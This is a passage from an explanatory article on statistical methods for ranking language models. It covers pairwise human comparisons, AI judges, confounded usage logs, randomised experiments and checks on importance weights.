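A reward model simulated the human choices in these tests, and it always preferred the answer it scored higher, apart from ties. Real people are less consistent and may have less in common with AI judges, so the gain could be smaller in practice. Sargent and colleagues also prove a limit on how far judges can replace people. If people's choices are noisy and the probability of asking them about some pair falls towards zero, no well-behaved estimator of that pair's win rate can keep improving at the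 usual rate of $1/\sqrt T$.

More data are useful. Sargent and colleagues cite an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard in which the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29.

### Missing pairs and cheaper comparisons

PP-Rank can't rank a pair that the platform had no chance of choosing. Zhang, Belloni and colleagues (2025), in *Fisher Random Walk*, use indirect comparisons instead. If model A's score exceeds B's by 1 and B's exceeds C's by 0.5, then A's exceeds C's by 1.5, even if nobody has compared A with C. The method combines all such chains of comparisons and lets the scores vary with the prompt. It can also reweight the data for a different mix of prompts, such as questions about different sports from those in the log. But it still relies on the Bradley–Terry model for each prompt.

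Developers can also rank models with fewer new comparisons. In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) use a language model to predict which prompts will produce a clear preference, and ask people about those prompts more often. They keep a running measure of the evidence for each model in a pair. In a simple case without prompt weights, each win might multiply a model's measure by 1.5 and each loss by 0.5. Testing stops when either measure reaches 20, which would take eight straight wins. This threshold limits the chance of declaring the worse model the winner to 5 per cent, however poor the predictions about prompts are. The method ranked models with about 7 to 22 per cent of the full evaluation budget.

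### When users choose the model themselves

According to *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), Arena's published procedure chooses pairs of models without regard to who the user is. In ordinary usage logs, people choose the model themselves, and the traits that influence their choice may also influence how they rate it, a problem statisticians call confounding.

Suppose experts rate a strong model's answers 0.6 and a weak model's 0.4, while beginners rate them 0.9 and 0.7. Both groups rate the strong model 0.2 higher. But if experts give 90 per cent of the strong model's ratings and beginners give 90 per cent of the weak model's, the logged averages are 0.63 and 0.67, and the weak model looks better. Collecting more ratings in the same proportions would not correct this. Weighting the ratings could, if the log recorded which raters were experts, but this information is often missing.

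Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, propose combining three sources of data. The first is the large usage log. The second is a small experiment that assigns models to users at random. The third is a simulator that runs each model again on stored prompts. They prove that the experiment and the simulator are enough to identify a model's value:

$$V(a)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim a(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r^*(x,y)\big]$$

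Here $r^*(x,y)$ is the average score that users in the experiment give to answer $y$ on prompt $x$. Random assignment ensures that the users who score an answer don't differ systematically by which model wrote it. The simulator shows how often model $a$ would write each answer.

The theorem applies only to models in the experiment, and a plain average of each model's randomised scores would already estimate its value without bias. The simulator extends the experiment by applying a scoring rule, learned from all the models' answers, to many new answers from each model. The simulator must reproduce everything that affects a model's output. Long conversations break this condition because a user's traits influence what they write next, and therefore what the model answers.

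The log can make the estimates more precise, but its ratings can't remove the confounding. One method uses the log's extra ratings to learn which features of an answer matter, then uses the experiment to estimate how users score them. Other methods use the experiment to correct a prediction based on the log, or fit both data sets together.

Jin and Syrgkanis compared these methods on 48 news articles with summaries from 20 models. They simulated both the log and the experiment from the same scored summaries. With 20,000 logged records and 100 to 800 randomised ones, the typical error in a model's estimated value was 0.084 using only the experiment and 0.048 using only the log. Learning the features from the log and the scores from the experiment reduced the error to 0.020. Adding a doubly robust correction raised it to 0.056, because the randomised sample was too small to estimate the correction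 well.

The log helped less with choosing the best model for each article. With 20,000 logged records and 20 randomised labels, the average loss in quality from choosing the wrong model was 0.0140 using the labels alone and 0.0120 with the best method that also used the log. With 200 randomised labels, the losses were 0.0118 and 0.0120. The gain at 20 labels may be chance, because the loss using labels alone differed by more than that between sets of runs. It was 0.0170 in the runs with 2,000 logged records, although the size of the log could not have affected it.

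In a test on software repairs, the log's extra information helped only when it was relevant to the goal. Features learned from properties such as patch size helped when the reward depended on those properties, but began to hurt as the reward depended more on whether the patch fixed the bug. Jin and Syrgkanis advise running a live randomised evaluation to confirm any decision to deploy a model.

### Checks before relying on an estimate

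The platform should record the probability of each choice at the time, along with who made the choice and which model wrote each answer. Reconstructing the probabilities later is risky. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used logs from 23 sessions to estimate how likely the system had been to choose each tool and style of reply, and its estimates for tools were off by an average of 0.157. Whether a user left a rating was also partly predictable, so the rated replies were not a random sample.

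To check whether the logged answers overlap enough with the new model's, an analyst can see whether the importance weights average about 1, as they should. In *OTROPE*'s simulation with the second-largest shift, the average was below 0.0006 in 95 per cent of runs, which would have revealed that the correction was missing. Without weights, the analyst can measure how far each of the new model's answers is from the nearest labelled one.

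The **effective sample size** shows whether a few records dominate the estimate, but it depends only on the relative sizes of the weights. If every weight in the sample is tiny and roughly equal, the effective sample size is high even though the log contains nothing like the new model's answers. It is therefore useful only after the check on the average weight.

One hundred new comparisons give a standard error of 0.036 for a model with a win rate near 0.84. They would reveal an error of 0.27, like the one importance weighting made for Claude, but would miss an error of 0.07 about half the time. They would also estimate Claude's win rate more accurately than OTROPE did from 1,400 old labels.

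AI judges can make estimates from a fresh sample more precise without importance weights, because the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same model. Suppose two models are evenly matched and a judge agrees with people on 80 per cent of pairs, with its mistakes equally common in both directions. With many unlabelled answers and the best value of $\lambda$, which is 0.6 here, the variance per human comparison falls from 0.25 to 0.16. The developer then needs 64 new human comparisons to get the precision that would otherwise require 100.
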